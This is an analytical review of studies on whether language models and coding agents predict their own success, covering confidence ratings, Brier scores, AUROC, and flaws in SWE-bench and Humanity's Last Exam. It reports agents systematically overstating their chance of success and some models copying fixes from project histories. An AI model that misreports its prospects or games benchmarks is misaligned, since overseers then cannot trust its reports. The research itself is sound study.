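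With the 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. A straight line through these two points has a slope of about 0.56 and a crossover point at about 66%.

The models behind these averages differed widely. The researchers' coefficient relating overconfidence to difficulty, roughly 1 minus the slope, averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, which implies slopes of about 0.83 and 0.27. DeepSeek-R1, at 0.053, was close to perfect. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, stated about 80% confidence on average and barely varied it with the margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, similar to those of the reasoning models.

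The flat response of most chat models is a real error. Poor information excused the low slope in the example of the 400 bugs, but it is hardly an excuse here, because the question states the margin, and it is clear even without knowledge of life tables that a guess is more likely to fall within 20 years of the truth than within one.

The life tables are public, and remembering them may have helped some reasoning models, but memory doesn't account for their whole advantage. Another model inspected the written reasoning and found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. It found almost no such evidence in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their coefficients of 0.180 and 0.327 were still well below those of most chat models. Restricting the analysis to answers that showed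 no sign of the tables left the chat models' average at 0.728.

LifeEval is the clearest demonstration of the hard–easy pattern in language models, but it does not directly address the question of the bug. The models gave their confidence together with a guess. More importantly, the difficulty comes from chance in the world rather than a lack of skill. A confidence of 10% for a 1-year margin reflects some information about human mortality and is no evidence that the model can identify a task it is likely to get wrong.

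### Ratings of confidence and effort

Later models, tested on a wider range of work, also became more overconfident as tasks got harder. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues gave 12 models 38 tasks from eight domains, including coding, mathematics and social reasoning. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones from benchmarks on which current models struggle. After each answer, the model rated several things from 1 to 10, including its effort, its ability to solve the task and its confidence in the answer.

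The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted accuracy from them. They reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success. The table gives the results in percentage points, and its averages cover all 12 models.

| Model | Confidence, standard | Confidence, hard | Effort, standard | Effort, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 | +1.5 | +25.7 |
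| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.5 | +19.6 | −16.9 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 | +1.8 | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 | +3.0 | +15.0 |
| Average of 12 models | +20.5 | +42.4 | −0.2 | +12.8 |

The gap grew from standard to hard tasks in all 12 models, with both effort and confidence ratings. On average, it grew by 13 points with effort and 22 with confidence. Effort ratings were also usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models used the whole scale for effort, while their confidence ratings varied much less. If a model nearly always rates its confidence 8 or 9, its ratings can't differ much between easier and harder tasks.

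The levels in this table are less reliable than the changes. A rating of 8 out of 10 does not mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right, and an effort rating has even less reason to match a probability. Rescaling the ratings differently would move the gaps up or down, and could turn Claude's slight underconfidence into overconfidence, but it is unlikely to remove an increase that all 12 models share.

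The rarity of underconfidence here does not count against the hard–easy pattern, because the "standard" questions varied widely in difficulty. The models averaged 94% on recognizing a speaker's intent, but 24% on finding checkmate in one move and 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters drawn in keyboard symbols. Averaging over all the questions would hide underconfidence on the easier ones.

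### Estimates without answers

In the experiments described so far, models rated answers they had just given. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, came closer to testing advance estimates. They showed a model ten questions and told it to "estimate how many questions you can answer correctly", giving only a number from 0 to 10. They collected its answers with a separate prompt and called this method answer-free confidence estimation. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, each at high-school, college and expert level. For comparison, the researchers also used the ordinary method, in which the model answers a question and states its confidence in the same response.

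| Model | ECE, confidence with the answer | ECE, estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 points | 13.2 points |

These are averages of the nine separate results. The paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The method cut Claude 3 Sonnet's error by 58%, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o, and cut GPT-4o's error by 43%.

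The improvement is large, but for two of the three models it came mainly from lower estimates rather than a better sense of difficulty. Xu and colleagues report that the estimates of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed fairly flat however well the models did, and that only GPT-4o's followed performance noticeably more closely. Simply lowering the estimates can also make calibration worse, as it did for Llama 3 70B on college biology. The model got about 90% of the questions right with either method, and its usual high confidence happened to match that accuracy, with an ECE of 1.4 points. The answer-free estimates raised the ECE to 17.1. Subtracting a constant from every estimate could produce much the same benefit and harm.

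Xu and colleagues describe their models as showing the human pattern but being less sensitive to difficulty than people. In the linear model, a low slope produces both results, provided that some of the tasks lie beyond the crossover point. For example, Llama 3.2 90B, one of the additional models they tested, estimated that it would get 80% of the high-school physics questions right and got 63%. On the expert questions, it estimated 74% and got 42%. Its estimate fell by 6 points while its accuracy fell by about 20, which gives a slope of 0.3.

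The comparison with people is less secure. It uses Moore and Healy's quizzes, in which students gave estimates before seeing the questions and after answering them. The students never gave estimates when they had read the questions but not answered them, as the models did.

One reported result does not fit the hard–easy pattern. On 100 difficult factual questions from a set called SimpleQA, GPT-4o's answer-free estimates averaged 25%, and it got 36% right. When it stated its confidence with each answer, its confidence averaged 87%, and it got 31% right. If the answer-free figures are right, asking in advance turned severe overconfidence into underconfidence on a hard test. But the same table gives the answer-free estimates an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6 points. The ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here, so at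 least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The level of the estimates also depended on irrelevant words in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues told Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet to answer as a person of a given race, gender and age, the models' estimates fell below their accuracy, which hardly changed. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt didn't let them reason about the questions before giving an estimate. Newer models that can reason first may do better.

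### Predictions before and after the same test

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had people and chatbots predict their score on a test, take it, and then estimate their score. In one test, they had to guess what 20 quick sketches depicted. Another had 22 trivia questions whose answers were hard to look up, and a third had 30 questions about life at an unnamed American university, such as whether one sports team had higher grades than another. Before predicting, everyone tried a few practice items and saw the correct answers. Between 110 and 164 people took each test. Each chatbot took the sketch test 30 times and each of the others 100 times.

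| Test | Participant | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 66% | 80% | 63% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50% | 72% | 5% |
| Trivia | People | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 78% | 63% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67% | 75% | 45% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 62% | 60% |
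| University | People | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| | GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 54% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 67% | 56% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 68% | 64% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 58% | 47% |

The advance predictions were poor guides to which model to use. In both question tests, GPT-4o predicted the highest score for itself, but a Claude Sonnet model scored highest. Choosing the model with the highest estimate for the trivia questions would have given 63% correct answers instead of 73%. When systems are compared by their predictions, differences in how high they tend to estimate can outweigh real differences in skill.

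The trivia results resemble the hard–easy pattern across models, because the best scorer was the only underconfident one and the worst scorer was the most overconfident. The university results fit less well, because GPT-4o was the most overconfident although Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lower. Underconfidence on easy work could not appear in either test, because all the questions were hard. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing alone would give 50%.

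After the test, participants knew the questions and how they had handled them, which should have improved their estimates. People's estimates moved closer to their scores on the sketches and, less clearly, on the university questions, but several chatbots' estimates moved further away. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognize ten of 20 sketches, recognized about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. Haiku was the only chatbot whose estimates improved in both the tests it took. Asking a model to reconsider after the work is done therefore may not correct a bad forecast.

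A possible reason is that models give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated each of the four options of a multiple-choice question separately. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answer seemed to come from a user, and from about 198% to 315% when it seemed to come from the model itself. The same effect may have raised the confidence that Michael and colleagues measured on HaluEval, where the prompt told the models that the supplied answers were their own. It would also help explain why estimates made without an answer were lower in the study by Xu and colleagues.

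The results of Cash and colleagues do not show how much chatbots misjudge their own success on ordinary questions. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, told Bittel in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have looked it up and been perfectly calibrated. The researchers chose tasks where looking up the answer was impossible. One model's 100 attempts at the same questions show how consistently it misjudges its success on them, but reveal little about other questions.

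### Newer models and harder questions

The best-known calibration figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts. Its makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Scale Labs, which runs a public ranking, asks each model for its confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them, so that large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026, from which these are taken:

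| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

Models with higher accuracy had smaller calibration errors, but this does not establish that they had become better at recognizing what they did not know. The same pattern would appear if all six models stated similarly high confidence and differed only in how many questions they answered correctly. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, and for these models that sum lies between 80% and 96%, with no clear tendency to rise or fall with accuracy. Only each model's average confidence could show which explanation is right.

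Faulty questions account for part of the error. If a question's official answer is wrong, the question looks very hard, and a model that gives the correct answer with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident. Such mistakes are therefore a particular danger in research on the hard–easy pattern. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Pro before and after the exam's defective items were revised. On the whole exam, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 points to 49. On the revised items alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 points to 45. The 49-point error on the corrected exam is still far too large to blame on the remaining mistakes.

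Models have also become better at the exam. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, with a score of 55.5%. If a model's confidence stays near 85% while its accuracy rises from 5% to 55%, its overconfidence falls from about 80 points to 30, even though it judges difficulty no better than before. Comparing overconfidence across model generations on the same test therefore doesn't separate gains in skill from gains in self-assessment.

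*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 frontier models by Brier score on 200 private questions, to avoid the risk that models had seen them before. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always do better than older ones. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right, so a buyer in 2026 still cannot infer good calibration from high accuracy. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, which agrees with the advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval. Two models beat the human tester, but one tester is too few for a reliable comparison with people.

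The linear model may also be too simple. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest problems as hard, but below that level their ratings barely followed their own success rate. A straight line fitted to such ratings would have a middling slope and wrongly suggest moderate sensitivity at every level of difficulty. The ratings would be of almost no use for problems of ordinary difficulty, where the decision to hand over a task is least obvious. Misleading details inserted into the problems did the most damage where the models had judged the problem easy, so a low difficulty rating did not mean that a model would resist them.

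Confidence was more useful for ranking problems in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. The model substantially overestimated its ability to resolve the conjectures, but its confidence still helped meaningfully in identifying the promising ones. The researchers conclude that mathematicians can use such estimates to choose where to spend time and resources, but should not yet rely on them to tell which problems a model is likely to resolve. Research conjectures include few easy problems, if any, so the study had little chance of detecting underconfidence.

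## Experiments with coding tasks

Coding benchmark tasks are more like the team's bug than test questions are. They can take dozens of steps, and a program can still mark the work by running tests the agent has never seen. But researchers usually pick tasks that leading models often fail, so these experiments provide more evidence about hard tasks than about easy ones.

### Predictions on short programming tasks

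Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which describes a Python function for the model to write in a single reply. They showed the model a task and asked only for its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. In a separate prompt, they asked it to write the function, then ran tests to check whether the function worked. They studied Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

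The first prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed.

More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general capability in the Llama and GPT families, but both did in the Claude family. Overconfidence may have fallen there only because the more capable models solved more tasks, as on Humanity's Last Exam. That would not explain the rise in AUROC, although most Claude models still ranked the tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models.

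Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment. Otherwise, a model asked whether it could write a short function could write and check the function in its hidden reasoning before reporting its confidence. That confidence would be an assessment of finished work, although it would look like a prediction. Telling the model not to solve the problem is no safeguard when nobody can see whether it complies.

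This precaution makes the experiment less realistic. The models had to produce a number at once, without considering what might go wrong, and few companies would use them that way for difficult work. The results may understate what the same models could do if allowed to reason first. On the lifespan questions, reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty much more closely than most chat models' confidence did.

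The team would welcome an estimate even if the model solved part of the task to produce it, as long as this took much less time than the job itself. For a short function, the estimate could save little time. For a bug that takes an hour to fix, a minute of reasoning adds little, and the agent can't finish the job by reasoning alone because it needs to open files and run commands. Longer tasks therefore allow advance estimates from models that reason.

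### Estimates before, during and after longer work

Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A technical problem reduced the set to 499. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings of a model separately, and left reasoning on in four of the ten. Each model had up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, to fix each issue. After every call, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The earliest estimate came after the first call, so it was not quite made in advance.

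Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked on each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

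The Sonnet models' rankings improved early in the work and later fell below their starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so a gap opened between the two groups and then closed. Several of these models ranked the tasks much better after submitting their work and reflecting on it. Models with reasoning on did no better than the others, and some did worse. This makes it less likely that the lack of reasoning explains the overconfidence on BigCodeBench, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

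In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent do the work and a second agent, running on the same model, estimate its chance of success. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the project's files and history but not change or run anything, which closely matches the team's situation. After the work, it could inspect the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

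| Model | Success rate | Advance estimate | After-the-fact estimate | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The advance estimates for GPT and Claude in this table are each model's success rate plus its published overconfidence. Gemini's estimates average 99%, which leaves almost no room to rate one task above another, so its AUROC is close to chance.

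For the advance estimates, the published expected calibration error equals the average overconfidence for GPT (35 points) and Gemini (77 points), and differs from it by only one point for Claude. The two can be equal only if the error has the same sign in every group of similar estimates. So even on the tasks they rated least promising, these models succeeded less often than they predicted, or at best about as often.

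Each model would have earned a better Brier score by stating its average success rate for every task. For GPT, whose average was 35%, the score would have been 0.23 instead of 0.33. Claude's would have been 0.20 instead of 0.34, and Gemini's 0.17 instead of 0.77. Because the AUROC is low, the estimates would be of little use for sorting bugs even if their general level were corrected.

The advance estimates may have ranked the tasks no better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.50. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so 0.50 is at the edge of the first interval and just inside the second. The intervals for the after-the-fact estimates are equally wide. All three models ranked the tasks better before the work than after it, but three independent models would agree on a direction by chance one time in four, and these three were not fully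 independent because they attempted the same 100 tasks.

Asking several models does not solve the problem. If an estimate above 50% counts as predicting success, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks before attempting them, but the shared prediction was right for only 13% of those tasks.

There may be a limit to how well any system can rank such tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes failures on SWE-bench Verified as largely silent and hard to foresee, and its method of estimating confidence from past experience had only a small advantage there. Similarly, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that corrected uncertainty scores predicted success on BigCodeBench hardly better than the average pass rate did. A low AUROC may therefore reflect poor information more than poor judgment. But poor information doesn't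 explain why the estimates were so high. In the example of the 400 bugs, the agent had an unreliable clue and was still right on average, while these models were at least 35 points too high.

#### Falling confidence

Kaddour and colleagues also had the estimating agent read the record of the work after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. The figures in brackets are AUROCs.

| Model | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
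|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell in all three models, and in Claude it fell on 97% of the tasks. This brought average confidence closer to the success rates, though Claude's ended 10 points below its success rate. But the drop did not indicate which tasks had failed. Average confidence on successful tasks stayed within 5 points of that on failed ones, and Claude's confidence fell more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64.

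Stopping Claude whenever its estimate of its success dropped below 30% would stop most of the successful work along with the failures. After Claude's estimating agent saw a finished patch, its average estimate returned to 61%.

Confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models and fell in the models Kaddour and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to look for signs of confusion. Either method could produce a drift that has little to do with the task, so a team should be cautious about treating a change in an agent's confidence as evidence about the bug.

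Studies of this kind can also overstate how well an AI system predicts its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over all steps of all tasks mixes real foresight with the difficulty of the task and how far the run has progressed. Both studies avoid part of this problem by comparing tasks at the same stage.

#### Seeing the finished patch

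An example from Kaddour and colleagues suggests why a finished patch may not help an agent predict success. The task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%, citing the risk that the coding agent would not have the exact name of the setting. After the work, another estimating agent judged the patch plausible and its logic sound, and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a solution that looks reasonable draws attention away from what makes the task difficult. Prompts that told the agent to look for bugs reduced this effect in two of the models.

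In a small check with 25 tasks, both models' estimates were too high whichever model had written the patch. The preference for their own answers seen in the experiments with test questions therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the overestimates. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models thus rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did solve more of the 100 tasks.

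After-the-fact estimates can be much better outside coding. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. Halfway through, none of the signals they examined had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the models' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the early lines was a poor guide to the final result. Coding plausibly differs because a coding agent never sees the tests that will decide whether its patch passes, while an agent that has found the right answer to a research question can see that it fits all the clues.

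### Confidence on the tasks that failed

Kaddour and colleagues also found that, across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. They conclude that an agent is 5.5 times more likely to be confident about a failure than to doubt a success.

This comparison is open to the sorting artefact because it divides the tasks by the outcome of a single attempt. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have only a limited number of confident failures. On average, the three models succeed on 28 of every 100 tasks and fail on 72. At least 70% of the tasks that a calibrated forecaster rates at 70% or more must succeed. With only 28 successes, it can give such a rating to at most 40 tasks, and at most 12 of these will fail, which is 17% of the 72 failures. The observed share of 62% is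 far above this limit, so the confident failures reflect real overconfidence.

The 11% figure is less informative. On tasks this hard, a calibrated forecaster should doubt many of its eventual successes. One that stated 28% for every task, for example, would be calibrated and would rate all of its successes below 30%. The agents doubted few of their successes because they gave high estimates for nearly every task, so the 11% does not show that they recognize the work they can do.

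The asymmetry thus reflects the models' general overconfidence. It does not show whether overconfidence changes with difficulty, because an agent may fail once at a task it usually solves.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can distort all these results, as wrong official answers distort results on Humanity's Last Exam. If a test rejects a correct patch, the agent looks more overconfident than it is.

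Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests a higher one. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model had solved all of them and the tests had rejected its solutions, its measured success rate would be about 16 percentage points too low.

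SWE-bench Pro, which Kaddour and colleagues used, is worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The table shows how much of the overconfidence in the advance estimates could remain after each of two corrections. Both assume that 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and that the models passed none of them. The third column assumes that the models actually solved all 30, and the last column leaves the 30 out.

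| Model | Overconfidence as published | If all 30 count as solved | If the 30 are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35 points | +5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77 points | +47 | +68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37 points | +7 | +25 |

The last column also assumes that the models' estimates were as high for the sound tasks as for the broken ones. All three models remain overconfident even in the extreme case, though GPT and Claude only slightly.

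Both corrections are probably smaller in reality, because models can pass many broken tasks. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public version of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Some faults have the opposite effect, because tests that accept bad work raise the measured success rate and so hide overconfidence. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem OpenAI's human reviewers selected most often was tests that check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, also found many tests that barely checked the required function. On SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the leading agents and rejected 19.78% of them.

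Memory also affects results on coding benchmarks. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some models copied solutions from the projects' histories on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one most teams apply. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had only stylistic faults, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments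 as a human developer would. Still, an agent's estimate of 72% is further from the actual success rate if success means a patch that the team would accept.

METR also had maintainers look at patches that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work for only one of 27 issues. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure, because METR's sample is very small and OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are bound to be more common.

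Faulty tests distort a study of the hard–easy pattern more than they distort a study of average overconfidence. A test that rejects good work makes a task look hard and the agent look overconfident, as a wrong official answer does. A test that accepts bad work makes a hard task look easy, so an agent that rightly doubts its chances looks underconfident. Together, the two faults can create both halves of the pattern. Repeating the attempts does not help, because the same fault recurs each time. Results from other models are a better check, because a test that another system regularly passes must accept at least some solutions.

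### Whether the easy half is missing

The coding studies have found a great deal of overconfidence and almost no underconfidence. Agents may still show the hard–easy pattern, because few of the tasks were easy for the models. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, far below the success rate of about 75% or 80% at which people shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results do not identify the tasks that a model would nearly always solve.

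BigCodeBench has more easy tasks. Barkan and colleagues do not report estimates by difficulty, even in their appendices, but for a separate experiment with paid contracts they listed 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that none had. Comparing a model's estimates on the two lists would usually be circular, because its own results helped to define them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had made the lists, so for these two models the lists are an independent measure of difficulty. Comparing their average estimate with their success rate on the 271 easy tasks would be a fair test of underconfidence, but the paper does not give these figures.

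The more recent *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected nearly all the data that such a test needs. Its tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, came from TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, with two small models that run on a personal computer. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then attempted the task up to 32 times, which gives a fairly precise success rate for each task.

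The estimates below are the success rates plus the published overconfidence.

| Model | TBLite: estimate | TBLite: success | Terminal-Bench: estimate | Terminal-Bench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set by nearly as much as their success fell, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. The slopes between the two sets are about 0.8 to 0.9, much higher than the roughly 0.3 that several models showed on test questions. Each model was overconfident by a fairly constant amount, but that amount differed greatly between models.

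Within a set, however, the estimates seem to have followed difficulty much less closely. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have received by stating 73% for every task. Subtracting its 13 points of overconfidence from every estimate would have improved the score only to about 0.19. GLM-5.2 could apparently tell which set was harder, but its estimates were of little use for choosing between two tasks in the same set. A straight line through its two averages would give an estimate of 108% for a task that it always solves, so the slope must be lower for the easiest tasks.

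The published examples show how large the errors on single tasks can be. On a task called token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Since GLM-5.2 usually passed, the test can't have been rejecting all correct work. On another task, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts (91%), so it was slightly overconfident even on an easy task. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate differences between the models. They don't report overconfidence by success rate for all the tasks, which would show whether overconfidence turns into underconfidence on easier tasks.

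The coding studies so far show that agents are overconfident on tasks they often fail, but they don't establish how accurate agents' predictions are on tasks they nearly always solve. That question will become easier to answer as models improve. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If GPT and Claude had kept giving advance estimates of 64% to 70% while their success rate rose to 80%, they would now be underconfident on the same benchmark. But GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points at a success rate of 73%, which suggests that newer models may also give higher estimates.

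### Forecasts of working time

None of these studies reports estimates of success by task length. Other researchers have asked agents to predict how long they will take to complete a task. A team could use these forecasts to plan its work. They can show a similar pattern, in which agents overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three leading agents of late 2026 the question about 222 coding, office, research and other tasks from 18 benchmarks. Each agent then did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit. The typical miss is the factor by which forecasts were typically too high or too low.

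| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical miss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 0.89 |

The slope relates the logarithm of the forecast to the logarithm of the actual time. At a slope of 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. At 0.89, the forecast is about eight times as long. The agents' forecasts therefore increased nearly in proportion to the actual time, with little sign of the compression that would correspond to the hard–easy pattern.

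The forecasts were still poor for single tasks. Fable's were only about 1.3 times too high overall, but its typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 2.6. A general correction would help most with Sol, whose forecasts were about three times too high overall.

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but these agents tend to overestimate it. Coding agents also expect to succeed more often than they do, so an agent can be too optimistic about success while being too pessimistic about speed. Agents may overestimate the time because models learn from human-written text how long such work takes people. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, though, two agents gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves, so they made some allowance for the difference.

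Older models did worse. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four of them on 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median time forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

One small model, OLMo3-7B, did show the pattern. Its time estimates were 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks and 0.4 times the actual time for very hard ones. But across all the tasks, its estimates had no correlation with the actual times, so the pattern here reflects an almost complete lack of information about the task, as it did in the students' guesses before each quiz.

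## Whether a model's estimate reflects its own ability or only the task's difficulty

Suppose the agent's advance estimates rank the team's bugs well, with an AUROC of 0.85. The estimates may reflect the agent's own abilities, such as which kinds of code it handles badly, or only how hard each bug would be for any system. Either would produce a good AUROC, because different systems tend to fail on the same tasks.

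If the agent can judge only how hard a bug is for agents in general, the team could get an equally good forecast from another model or from a simple predictor trained on old bug reports. The estimate would also be useless for choosing between two agents. For example, a forecaster with only that information about 100 bugs would make the same predictions for agent A as for agent B.

| Bugs | Solved by | Forecast for either agent |
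|---|---|---|
| 40 | both agents | 95% |
| 10 | only agent A | 50% |
| 10 | only agent B | 50% |
| 40 | neither agent | 5% |

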